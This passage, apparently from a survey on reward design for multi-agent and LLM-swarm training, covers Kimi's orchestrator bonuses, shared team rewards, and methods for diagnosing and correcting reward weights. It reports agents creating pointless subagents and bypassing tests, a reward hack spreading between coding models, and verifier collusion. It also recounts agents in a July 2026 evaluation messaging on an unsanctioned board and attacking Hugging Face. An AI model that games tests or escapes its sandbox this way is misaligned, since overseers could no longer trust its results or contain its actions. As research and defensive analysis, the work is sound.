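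| Divides the task well | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Works alone, adds ten vague subtasks | 0.60 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Works alone, adds ten trivial subtasks | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

An untrained orchestrator divides tasks clumsily. Without bonuses, it gets more reward by working alone, so it stops delegating before it has learned to do it well. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. A positive λ1 makes even clumsy delegation score higher than working alone, but then creating ten pointless subagents scores higher than dividing the work well. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism, and added r_finish to prevent it. In the example, λ2 puts the good division ahead of the vague subtasks, but it doesn't help against trivial subtasks, such as counting to ten, because subagents always finish them.

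Moonshot reduces both weights to zero over the course of training, so that the final policy optimises the task itself. In the example, with the two weights equal, dividing the task well gets a higher total reward than the trivial subtasks once the weights fall below about 0.17. That threshold depends on how much delegation improves the result, so a small constant weight that works for one task may fail on another. If delegation makes no difference to r_perf, any positive weight still favours it, so only zero is right for every task.

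The effect of lowering the weights gradually also depends on the training algorithm. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a bonus with a smaller weight has less effect on the update. With GRPO's division, which Li and colleagues studied, if the attempts differed only in the bonus, lowering its weight wouldn't reduce its effect until the weight reached zero.

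Removing the bonuses doesn't by itself remove the pointless subagents, because an orchestrator that does all the work itself scores 0.60 with or without them. Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Dividing a 60-step task equally among three subagents takes 21 critical steps, one to create them and 20 for the work, while dividing it into 58, 1 and 1 takes 59. The limit therefore rewards useful division, but it doesn't penalize all wasted computation. Adding seven subagents that each waste five steps to the equal division raises the total number of steps from 61 to 96 but leaves the critical steps at 21.

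The training tasks also encourage delegation, which makes it harder to tell how much the weights contributed. Moonshot made many of the tasks too long for one agent to finish within its step limit, but didn't tell the model to delegate. On WideSearch, a test of broad web searches, the swarm scored 79.0 and a single agent 72.7, but these scores compare two ways of running the model and don't show how it would have performed if trained without the bonuses.

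### What Moonshot leaves out

*Kimi K2.5* describes the reward without giving values for λ1 and λ2 or formulas for r_parallel and r_finish. Zhang notes that the schedule is also undisclosed and that outsiders can't reproduce the training from the published details. In the launch post, Kimi adds only that the shaping favours parallelism early and gradually shifts towards task success. Moonshot reports that parallelism kept rising during training. If it was still rising after the bonuses had become small, the orchestrator had presumably learned that delegation helps, but checking this would require the schedule.

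The definition of r_parallel matters as much as its weight. Moonshot labels it an "instantiation reward", which suggests it rewards the creation of subagents. Zhang describes it as a reward for real speedup over working in sequence, which pointless subagents wouldn't produce. A help page for the next model, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, lists "true parallelism achieved" alongside result quality and subtask completion. This could be a better reward term or a looser description of the same one.

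In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average. It saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This doesn't show that the training bonus caused the extra subagents, but a reward that counted subagents would rank the two models wrongly on speed.

Later Kimi publications add little about the reward. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page, the swarm version of Kimi K3 uses the same training method and can run up to 300 subagents. The launch post from Kimi (2026) does not describe a swarm reward and leaves training details to the technical report. The abstract of that report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions reinforcement learning for agents but not the orchestrator.

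### Other ways to collect the bonus

Zhang lists five kinds of reward hacking that recur in teams of language models:

- Pseudo-parallelism: the orchestrator creates subagents that do no useful work.
- Free-riding: the problem with team rewards described earlier.
- Communication padding: agents write longer messages because a judge scores the messages.
- Tool spam: agents make redundant tool calls because each successful call earns a reward.
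- Verifier collusion: the judge is a language model from the same family as the agents, and the two drift together until its score carries no information.

Pseudo-parallelism, padding and tool spam come from rewarding a means to the goal rather than the goal. Designers can often fix them with the gating described earlier, rewarding tool calls only when the task succeeds. Verifier collusion is different because the score stops measuring quality. Changing the score's weight can then limit its influence but can't make it measure quality again.

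Zhang also suspects that adding reward terms gives agents more to exploit, because reported gains tend to be smaller for methods with many shaping terms than for those with few. This evidence is weak, since each method is compared with its own baseline on its own tasks. Zhang calls the idea a hypothesis.

### One reward for the whole swarm

Moonshot avoids the question of how to reward each subagent by not training them. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, a paper from November, instead trained every member of a swarm. All members are copies of one small model, with no leader and no assigned roles. Each works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send messages and when to read them. They all receive the same team reward,

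R = S (1 − λc),

where S is 1 if at least one agent finds the answer and 0 otherwise, c is the fraction of the team's token allowance that it used, and λ = 0.25. There is no bonus for messages.

The formula penalizes token use only when the team succeeds. A team that succeeds after using its whole token allowance still gets 0.75, and a team that fails gets 0 no matter how few tokens it used. If the formula also penalized token use in failed attempts, a team that expected to fail would do best to give up at once.

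The weight λ = 0.25 has less influence than it appears to. Jha and colleagues sample eight team attempts at each problem and, as in GRPO, divide each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. When all eight attempts succeed, their rewards differ only through token use, and the division cancels λ. The weight matters mainly when some attempts succeed and others fail.

Jha and colleagues compared a team reward with individual rewards on two tasks. In the first, each of four agents holds a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete sorted list. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, while teams whose agents were each rewarded only for submitting a correct list themselves succeeded 13% of the time. The individually rewarded agents increasingly read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually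 stopped sending theirs. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so the agents faced a social dilemma even though they were copies of the same model.

In the second task, agents search a branching set of rooms for an exit. Any agent can find it alone, and a teammate's report of a dead end helps any agent that reads it. Individual rewards worked about as well as the team reward. Whether self-interest is enough therefore depends on the task, as it did in the public goods game and the road network. Jha and colleagues argue for the shared reward because it worked in both of their tasks, so a designer can use it without first knowing the problem's structure.

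They tested only fully individual and fully shared rewards. Sending a number uses only a few tokens, so a small weight on the teammates' success might also have been enough. The evidence is also limited because the models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and each condition had a single training run. Teams trained on the team reward with four agents kept an advantage over the alternatives with twelve, but every method struggled to collect the numbers from sixteen agents.

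### When one agent's hack spreads

So far, agents have learned to exploit a reward by training on it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that agents can also learn the exploit from a teammate without any training of their own.

They first trained four open-weight models to write programs, with one reward for passing automatic tests and another for using the right format. The tests could be bypassed, and the models had earlier trained on documents containing some information about how the tests worked. All four learned to bypass them. The test result was a faulty measure of a working program, and no positive weight on it would have separated a real solution from a bypass, so this wasn't misweighting.

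Hu and colleagues used two of the trained models as sources, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and one on Gemma-3-12B. They showed 14 other models a few of a source's programs for other tasks, all of which had passed the tests, and asked them to solve new tasks. They counted a hack only if the new program contained a known bypass, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check. The table gives the percentage of programs that were hacks:

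| Model | 3 Qwen examples | 10 Qwen examples | 10 Gemma examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8 | 76.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0 | 16.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The other six models, all open-weight, stayed at about 1% or below. The two sources favoured different bypasses, and Hu and colleagues think the Qwen source's bypass spread more easily because it looked like ordinary project code. A low rate doesn't always mean a model is honest, since a weaker model may fail to understand the bypass or carry it out.

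Whether a model hacks can also depend on how the models work together. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack on its first attempt. But when it failed, saw the test results and tried again with ten Qwen examples in view, it produced a hack in about 25% of episodes. Llama-3.3-70B never copied a hack from the Qwen examples in the table's setting. But when the Qwen source instead wrote plans for Llama and revised them after each failure, Llama produced hacks on 41% of problems, compared with none when the planner was untainted. A team that tests its agents in only one of these arrangements could easily miss the problem.

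Hu and colleagues also had each model in a chain learn from the previous model's programs, so that only the first saw the source's work. To find when hacks spread, let x be the share of hacks among the passing programs, and assume it is small. A model that sees k of these programs sees a hack with probability about kx and then copies it with probability θ, so hacks make up about kxθ of its attempts. If honest solutions make up a share u of its attempts, the share of hacks among the next passing programs is about (kθ/u)x. Hacks spread if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

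With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.63 if the coder can honestly solve 80% of the tasks, but 2 if it can solve only 25%. In the experiments, honest solutions also generally diluted the hacks on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks the hacks persisted in several chains. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro that began with the Gemma source, the hacks became more common, and comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive.

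The faulty tests could also affect which coder got the work. When models acting as orchestrators chose among four coders based on their past programs and test results, several chose the hacking coder more often than they chose a version of it that didn't hack. Hacks also survived when another model combined several coders' programs into one, but almost never if an honest coder had also passed the tests.

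Asking coding models to review their own work reduced hacking for every model tested, but most still produced some hacks. A separate verifier model blocked most hacks, and several verifiers let almost none through, though even those rejected some correct programs. Most verifiers accepted more hacks when they could see that a program had passed the ordinary tests, so it helps to hide this faulty score from the verifier. These verifiers were existing models given instructions, and training one would require designing a reward for it too.

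### Could a team reward teach self-sacrifice?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Some gave up their own score to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to score well.

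One conjecture, from September 2026, is that the model had earlier trained in groups where each agent's reward was the sum of all members' scores. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their task, so the expected total is 1. If one gives up its attempt and gathers information that raises the others' chances to 40%, the total rises to 1.6. That agent's expected reward falls by 0.2 under an individual reward but rises by 0.6 under the shared sum, so training on the sum would reinforce the sacrifice. With the weight w from the public goods game, the sacrifice increases the agent's expected reward when w is above 0.625. An agent that had learned to make this sacrifice might continue to do so in an evaluation where agents don't share scores.

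Some evidence is consistent with the agents having shared a reward. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to work together through a communication tool. It also found rare cases in training where agents without that tool collaborated through other channels, which it believes began as generalisation from multi-agent training. Some agents in the July incident helped others after solving their own tasks. But OpenAI's statements are about communication and don't establish whether the agents shared a reward, or with what weight. OpenAI used team rewards in Dota 2 and hide-and-seek, but this shows only that it knew the technique.

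Experiments by Jha and colleagues support part of the mechanism, since a shared reward taught agents to send information that helped only their teammates. However, sending it took just a few tokens, and the agents had no individual scores that doing so could lower.

The agents may also have been following instructions. Training that rewards subagents for the orchestrator's success could teach them to do whatever a coordinator asks, without concern for the group's total. In METR's account, agents seemed to treat assignments on the message board as orders, and many of the sacrifices followed explicit signals from agents recruiting others. Other cases fit the conjecture better. The first agents to take such risks did so unprompted and gave altruistic reasons, and one agent weighed the benefit to the group against the risk to itself.

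The two explanations predict different behaviour. If the agents learned to make sacrifices from a shared reward, they should make them more often as the benefit to the group grows, even when nobody asks. If they learned to obey, they should make sacrifices when asked, whether or not doing so helps. Researchers could test this by training some copies of a model with individual rewards and others with shared rewards, then giving both sets the same message board and scoring each agent separately.

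## How can a gap between reward and intent be detected?

A fleet may behave badly even when its reward favours good behaviour, because the agents can fail to learn it. Designers often respond by changing a weight and training again, which may not address the cause. To tell whether the weights or the learning caused the bad behaviour, a designer needs a joint policy known to be better than the learned one.

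### Compare a good policy with the learned one

The designer runs both policies and adds up the proxy reward over all the agents. The designer then checks whether any single agent could earn more by abandoning the good policy while the others keep to it.

| Total proxy reward of the good policy | Can one agent gain by leaving it? | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the learned policy's | Either | The reward is misspecified |
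| Higher | Yes | The agents' incentives |
| Higher | No | Learning or equilibrium selection |

The fleet with a throughput weight of 0.8 had a misspecified reward, because reckless driving scored higher than brisk driving. Better training would therefore make reckless driving more likely.

In the aisle with the correct collision weight of −0.3, the incentives are at fault. The robots earn more in total if one gives way, but the robot that waits would gain 0.2 by going instead.

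In the task with one key and two doors, the agents failed to learn to pass on the key, although doing so was in both agents' interest. They failed even when Malenfant and Richards told each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key.

If the agents train on difference rewards, the designer should compare the group objective G instead of the total reward. If a second robot starts guarding a door that needs only one guard, each robot's difference reward is 0, so the total falls from 1 to 0 even though the door is just as safe.

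Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an agent's deviation gain, which measures the temptation to leave a joint policy π:

Δ_i(π) = max J_i(π_i′, π_−i) − J_i(π).

Here J_i is agent i's expected return, π_−i stands for the other agents' policies, and the maximum is over every policy π_i′ that agent i could adopt. A joint policy is an equilibrium exactly when every agent's deviation gain is zero. A bad policy can also have zero gain, as when both robots drive into the aisle at a weight of −0.3, so the designer has to measure the gain at the good policy.

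The procedure identifies the kind of fault, but not which number to change. Suppose the collision weight is −0.4 when it should be −0.8. Giving way still earns more in total (1 against 0.2) and the waiting robot still gains by going (0.1), so the procedure gives the same result as when the weight is correctly set to −0.3. Either a heavier collision penalty or a weight on the other robot's payoff would remove the gain.

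In a large game, nobody can compute the maximum, but the designer can freeze every agent except one at the good policy and train that one on its own reward. If it finds a policy that earns more, it has an incentive to leave the good policy. If it doesn't, a better policy may still exist that training missed. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) trained such agents, called exploiters, against fixed opponents. In some competitive games the exploiters scored lower than agents that had never met those opponents, so training had missed better policies. The test also misses gains that require two agents to change together, such as a truce between rival teams.

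If nobody knows the best joint policy, a better one is enough. The designer can script it, have people control the agents, or train one central controller on a small version of the task. An earlier stage of training sometimes provides it.

### One reward, two learning algorithms

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a version of the Harvest game in which an agent can "tag" another to remove it for 25 steps. The agents learned with DQN, an algorithm that trains on stored past experience.

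At first the agents moved at random and collected almost as many apples as they ever would. After about 900 episodes, they were so fast that they stripped the map bare early in each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at first. The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

The random agents can serve as the better policy here. They earned more than twice as much of the same reward as the skilled agents did at the low point, so the reward ranks the two policies correctly. But any one agent could have earned more by harvesting quickly while the others wandered, which suggests that the problem lies in the incentives. A single agent on a smaller map learned to harvest sustainably with the same reward, which supports this diagnosis.

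Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, compared DQN with PPO, a common algorithm that trains only on recent behaviour. The DQN agents eventually recovered from over-harvesting, but the PPO agents never did, under any training settings or training length the researchers tried. They tentatively suggest that once every agent is greedy, PPO has only greedy behaviour to learn from. They ran the DQN comparison only once, though it reproduces the recovery that Perolat and colleagues had found.

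The PPO and DQN agents had the same reward, so the reward can't explain why one group recovered and the other did not. Compared with the DQN agents, the PPO agents seem to have failed at learning. A designer who had seen only the PPO agents might well have decided that the reward needed a penalty for taking the last apples, and such a penalty might have worked.

The way the DQN agents recovered may not be what a designer wants either. They tagged each other, which left fewer agents harvesting at any time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

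They also measured who gained from tagging, using a Schelling diagram. This plots the average return of each type of agent against the number of agents of one type. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixture, so in equilibrium everyone tags. Yet the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag. If that mixture is the reference, the incentives are at fault again. The diagnosis therefore depends on the reference policy, and a designer should decide which outcome is acceptable before blaming the weights, the incentives or the algorithm.

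### Four measures of a group

An individual agent's return says little about the state of a group, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four group metrics. Let R_i be agent i's total reward in an episode of T steps, and N the number of agents. Averaged over episodes, the metrics are:

- Efficiency: U = (R_1 + … + R_N) / T, the group's reward per step.
- Equality: E = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ_i R_i), which is 1 when all agents earn the same.
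- Sustainability: S = (t_1 + … + t_N) / N, where t_i is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward.
- Peace: P = (NT − K) / T, where K is the number of steps that agents spend removed from the game, added up over all agents. This is the average number of agents in play, and Caftory and colleagues also divide it by N to get a share.

Sustainability (S) is about 500 if agents collect apples evenly over 1,000 steps, and about 100 if they take them all evenly over the first 200. In the Harvest experiment, sustainability fell steadily while efficiency was still high, which was an early warning of the collapse. Peace rose over the same period because the agents had stopped tagging, so a designer watching only that metric would have thought things were improving. Later, efficiency and sustainability recovered while peace declined.

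When one agent earns everything, E is 1/N, so the same extreme inequality scores 0.5 in a pair and 0.1 in a group of ten. Negative rewards can also make E fall outside its range. For example, returns of 3 and −2 give −1.5. Leibo and colleagues avoid this by counting negative returns as zero.

A more basic limitation is that efficiency, equality and sustainability are all calculated from the agents' rewards, so any mistake in the rewards also distorts these metrics. A warehouse fleet that earns a bonus for smooth driving could score well on all three without delivering a parcel. The warehouse should calculate the metrics from deliveries and injuries instead.

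### Logs and sweeps

Logging each reward term separately takes little effort and catches many problems. Suppose a fleet's total reward rises from 10 to 11 during training. The log may show that the delivery term fell from 9 to 4 while the smooth-driving term rose from 1 to 7. The designer should also log quantities that have no weight in the reward, such as near misses with people, because training may make them worse while raising the reward. Separate logs for each robot also reveal which robots are idle.

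A sweep retrains the agents under many different weights. Behaviour may change only at a threshold, as in the public goods game, so a narrow sweep could miss the threshold and make the weight seem irrelevant. If no weight produces the good behaviour, the reward terms, the incentives or the algorithm need checking. If the same weights produce different outcomes across runs, equilibrium selection is a likely cause, as in Devlin and Kudenko's matching game.

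The sweep should also vary the number of agents, because such a threshold can change with group size. Caftory and colleagues argue that hand-shaped rewards are generally specific to one environment and population size, though they don't test this.

Sweeps soon require a lot of compute. A reward with four terms has three independent ratios, so trying five values of each, with three fleet sizes and five runs per setting, takes 1,875 training runs. A designer with less compute can start with a coarse grid and add runs where behaviour changes abruptly.

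### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that trained together may do well only because they have adapted to each other's behavior. Melting Pot, the test suite of Leibo and colleagues, checks for this in 21 games. The developers first train separate "background" agents. They then put these into the games with the agents under test, which have never encountered them and can't learn during the test. Like the original, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that agents are already familiar with the environment, so that only the social situation is new.

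The suite has about 85 scenarios, of three kinds:

- In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the strangers, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders.
- In visitor mode, the strangers are in the majority, and the agents under test have to fit in with established conventions.
- In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same agent.

A visitor test would catch the warehouse robot that learned to drive into the aisle without checking because its partner always gave way.

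Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on individual rewards and again on a team reward. In two coordination games, two of the algorithms scored about as well in training with either reward, but the agents trained on the team reward scored closer to random when they played with unfamiliar agents. They had learned only to cooperate, so selfish agents could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only agents trained on the team reward did significantly better than random ones.

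The universalisation tests exposed a different weakness. In a game about running chemical reactions, one algorithm did well in training and with unfamiliar agents, but badly when copies of a single agent filled every role. Some agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest. This may not matter to a designer who wants a fixed division of labour, but it probably should matter to one whose fleet has to replace broken robots.

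Measuring the strangers' own returns can reveal harm to outsiders. On average, the strangers earned more alongside agents trained on the team reward. In a version of the game of chicken, they earned far more, but their returns were slightly less equal.

Melting Pot tests whether agents' good behaviour depends on familiar partners. It scores agents by the rewards built into each game, so it can't show that those rewards are wrong. To look for misspecification, a designer can also measure the intended objective in the same scenarios.

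### Comparing the reward with people's preferences

People can often say which of two recorded runs is better even if nobody can write down the true reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such comparisons to calculate the trajectory alignment coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's and the reward's rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

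In their driving example, a safe trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, but agrees with the rest of the ranking. The two rankings then agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A crash penalty above 90 would raise the coefficient to 1.

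The designer can calculate the coefficient without training any agents. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves it unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping if the runs being compared have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Six saw the coefficient and five did not. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the first group and 20% for the second. The first group also reported a lower workload, although they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the second. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were small. The second group's mean and standard error match what one complete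 success and four complete failures would give, so one or two people could have changed the result considerably.

The coefficient counts every pair equally. A reward that gets 147 of 148 pairs right scores 0.99, even if it ranks a crash higher in the remaining pair. The coefficient also covers only recorded behaviour, so it would have missed the flat-out driving that only a stronger fleet discovered.

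The coefficient can reveal a misspecified reward, but not a bad incentive within a group. In the aisle with a collision weight of −0.3, the robots would collide every time, yet a coefficient calculated from the total reward of whole-group runs would be 1. This is because the total reward ranks the outcomes exactly as the designer does, with one robot going above both going, and both going above both waiting.

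### Detecting unusual policies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* includes Polynomaly, a benchmark for detecting harmful policies without access to the true reward. A detector receives an unknown policy and a trusted one that people have judged acceptable. It runs the unknown policy, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the states that arise, and combines the differences into an anomaly score. One detector averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence and another averages the Hellinger distance, both standard measures of the difference between probability distributions. A third uses the range of the Hellinger distances.

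The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guesses would have an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
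| Merging, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong measure | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong measure | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Average scores were highest on the two misweighting tasks, which is encouraging for designers concerned mainly with weights, but the samples are tiny. The merging task with misweighting has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so one pair changes the result by almost five percentage points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. On that task, all three detectors scored 0.824, the same as a detector that flags every policy.

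These detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how harmful it is. A much better policy could therefore trigger an alarm, and a policy that behaves normally except at one critical moment could be missed because its average difference is low.

Stress tests examine the evaluator instead. The tester changes something that shouldn't affect the score, such as the formatting of an answer or a quirk of the simulated physics, and separately something that should. If the irrelevant change has a large effect on the score, agents can probably exploit it. In hide-and-seek, a tester could prevent "surfing", where agents move a box while standing on it. A large drop in the seekers' reward would show how much they relied on it. The change must leave the real task intact, and shortening an answer, for example, may remove a necessary step. In a group, other agents may also react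 to the change, so it helps to rescore recorded runs before letting the agents act again.

Researchers have tested the group metrics, Schelling diagrams and tests with unfamiliar partners on agents that learned separately, but the experiments with Polynomaly and the trajectory alignment coefficient each trained a single policy. The difference matters because a group can fail even when no member behaves unusually. In the charging example, each robot charges exactly as a trusted robot would. A detector would find nothing by examining one robot at a time, so it would have to compare joint actions.

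### When a check becomes a target

Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective, but warn that the policy will then optimise against it, so the detector must withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. For example, an agent could learn to take harmful actions only rarely, keeping its average difference from the trusted policy low.

The group metrics are also easy to exploit. Agents rewarded for sustainability alone could get a nearly perfect score by ignoring the apples until the last step and then collecting one each. Rewarding one metric can lower another. When Caftory and colleagues trained agents on a learned reward for efficiency, equality steadily declined under one of their two methods.

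Muslimani and colleagues turned the trajectory alignment coefficient into Soft-TAC, a training objective for rewards learned from people's comparisons. In three simulated tasks, these rewards worked at least as well as rewards trained in the usual way, so the coefficient can be useful for training as well as for checking. But a reward fitted to a set of comparisons will agree with most of them, so a high coefficient on those pairs is no longer good evidence that the reward matches the intent. To check that, the designer needs new comparisons, preferably of behaviour that agents discovered after the fitting.

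Melting Pot protects its tests by never letting agents train with the background population. The universalisation test lacks this protection because it needs no unfamiliar agents. Leibo and colleagues point out that a developer could easily include the universalisation test in training, and it would then no longer test generalisation.

Even a detector that is not used in training can become a target if the designer keeps retraining until a policy passes. Suppose the detector catches 80% of harmful policies and passes 90% of good ones, and a bad reward produces harmful policies in 90% of runs. The first policy to pass then has a two-in-three chance of being harmful. If the designer first repairs the reward so that only 10% of runs produce harmful policies, that chance falls to about 2%.

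## How can the weights be corrected?

Most designers who know that the weights are at fault change one of them and train again. Researchers have tried four ways to replace this trial and error: inferring the intended weights from the ones the designer wrote, searching for weights that lead to good outcomes, learning a reward from judgements of whole episodes, and having a language model write the reward. All four still need a statement of what the designer wants, and that statement can be wrong in the same ways as the weights.

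### Inferring the intended weights

A designer usually picks weights that work in the particular situations they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed that a robot treat its reward as good evidence about what the designer wants in those situations and weak evidence about anything else.

Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, M̃ the environment they were written for, and φ̃ the average total of each reward term when an agent optimises w̃ in M̃. The probability that some other weights w are the intended ones is

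P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone looks at the written weights. w·φ̃ measures how good the behaviour produced by the written weights would be if w were right, and β measures how reliably the designer picks good weights. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have written, so the formula compares the designer's choice with the alternatives.

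In the warehouse fleet, suppose the designer tested only the careful, brisk and reckless policies and chose a throughput weight of 0.6 from four options. If all four were equally likely beforehand and β is 5, the formula gives:

| Throughput weight | Policy it produces in testing | Probability that it is the intended weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Careful | 9% |
| 0.4 | Brisk | 34% |
| 0.6 | Brisk | 40% |
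| 0.8 | Reckless | 17% |

The inference gives a weight of 0.4 almost as high a probability as 0.6, because both produce brisk driving. Once the fleet can also drive flat-out, a fleet that treats 0.6 as the true weight will do so, because flat-out driving scores 8.4 and brisk driving scores 8. Averaged over the four possible weights, flat-out driving scores only about 7.4, so a fleet that uses the inference keeps driving briskly.

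This depends on the list of options. If the designer had listed 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, flat-out would average about 8.8 and the fleet would switch to it. The list of possible rewards is now the proxy, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the method can't be expected to work unless the list includes something close to the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's map had only dirt and grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour on the designer's map, so the inference leaves that weight uncertain. The robot then plans for the worst plausible weight at each step. In the tests, such robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The task was much harder for every method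 when the robot first sorted the terrain into known types, because it could mistake lava for the target. The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good.

With several learners, φ̃ is no longer well defined, because they can reach different equilibria. In the aisle with a collision weight of −0.8, the pair earns 1 per encounter if one robot learns to yield, but 0 in the equilibrium where both randomise. With β at 5, exp(β w·φ̃) is about 148 times larger when one robot yields, so the inference depends on which equilibrium the designer expected. A weight between agents can also mask an error in the collision weight, so good behaviour doesn't show which of the two weights the designer meant.

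There appears to be no published version of inverse reward design for agents that learn separately. The closest work is multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from recorded behaviour. It has the same difficulty, as *MA-UITD* (2026) acknowledges: when agents have different rewards, their behaviour doesn't determine those rewards without further assumptions. *MA-UITD* therefore looks for one representative set of rewards and does not claim to recover the true ones.

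### Searching for weights that lead to good outcomes

A designer who can measure good outcomes can automate the trial and error of choosing reward weights. An inner loop trains the agents with one set of weights, and an outer loop scores the trained agents on an outer objective and adjusts the weights.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) did this for Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The real goal is to win, but a single result after 4,500 actions is too little feedback, and agents trained on it alone learned nothing. Each of the 30 agents therefore had its own reward weights for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent.

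The agents trained on these rewards by playing with and against each other. From time to time, the program compared each agent with another chosen at random. If the first agent's estimated chance of winning was too low, it copied the other's policy, reward weights and training settings. Each copied weight and setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before the next change. A weight needs a net four increases to double, so large changes happen only if agents with the intermediate values also win games.

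The weights kept changing during training. The weight for picking up the opponents' flag started large and shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for losing a flag roughly doubled. So no fixed set of weights was correct throughout. This fits the idea that the weights are tools for teaching particular skills better than the idea that they are guesses about what the designer values.

The agents with learned weights won more often than strong human players, while agents trained on the game's standard points did not. This comparison overstates the benefit of learning the weights, because the stronger agents also had a new memory design and trained in a population.

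The outer objective was to win against the rest of the population on randomly generated maps. It missed a weakness that two professional game testers found by studying the agents' preferred routes on one fixed, complex map. After six hours, the testers could beat the agents consistently on that map, but they won only 25% of games on random maps. Jaderberg and colleagues also note that the outer search is greedy, so it can discard weights that would have led to better results later.

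### A planner that sets taxes

A tax changes how much an agent gains from earning more, so a planner that sets tax rates also sets reward weights. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained such a planner in a simulated economy where four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The agents learn to maximise a utility that rises with after-tax income and falls with work. The planner learns to maximise social welfare by setting the rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents.

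Training the agents and the planner together was unstable. If the planner started learning too early, it failed to improve, because the behavior of agents that hadn't yet learned to work was a misleading guide to each tax's effects. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under random taxes. The same problem affects anyone who judges a set of weights before the agents have adapted to it.

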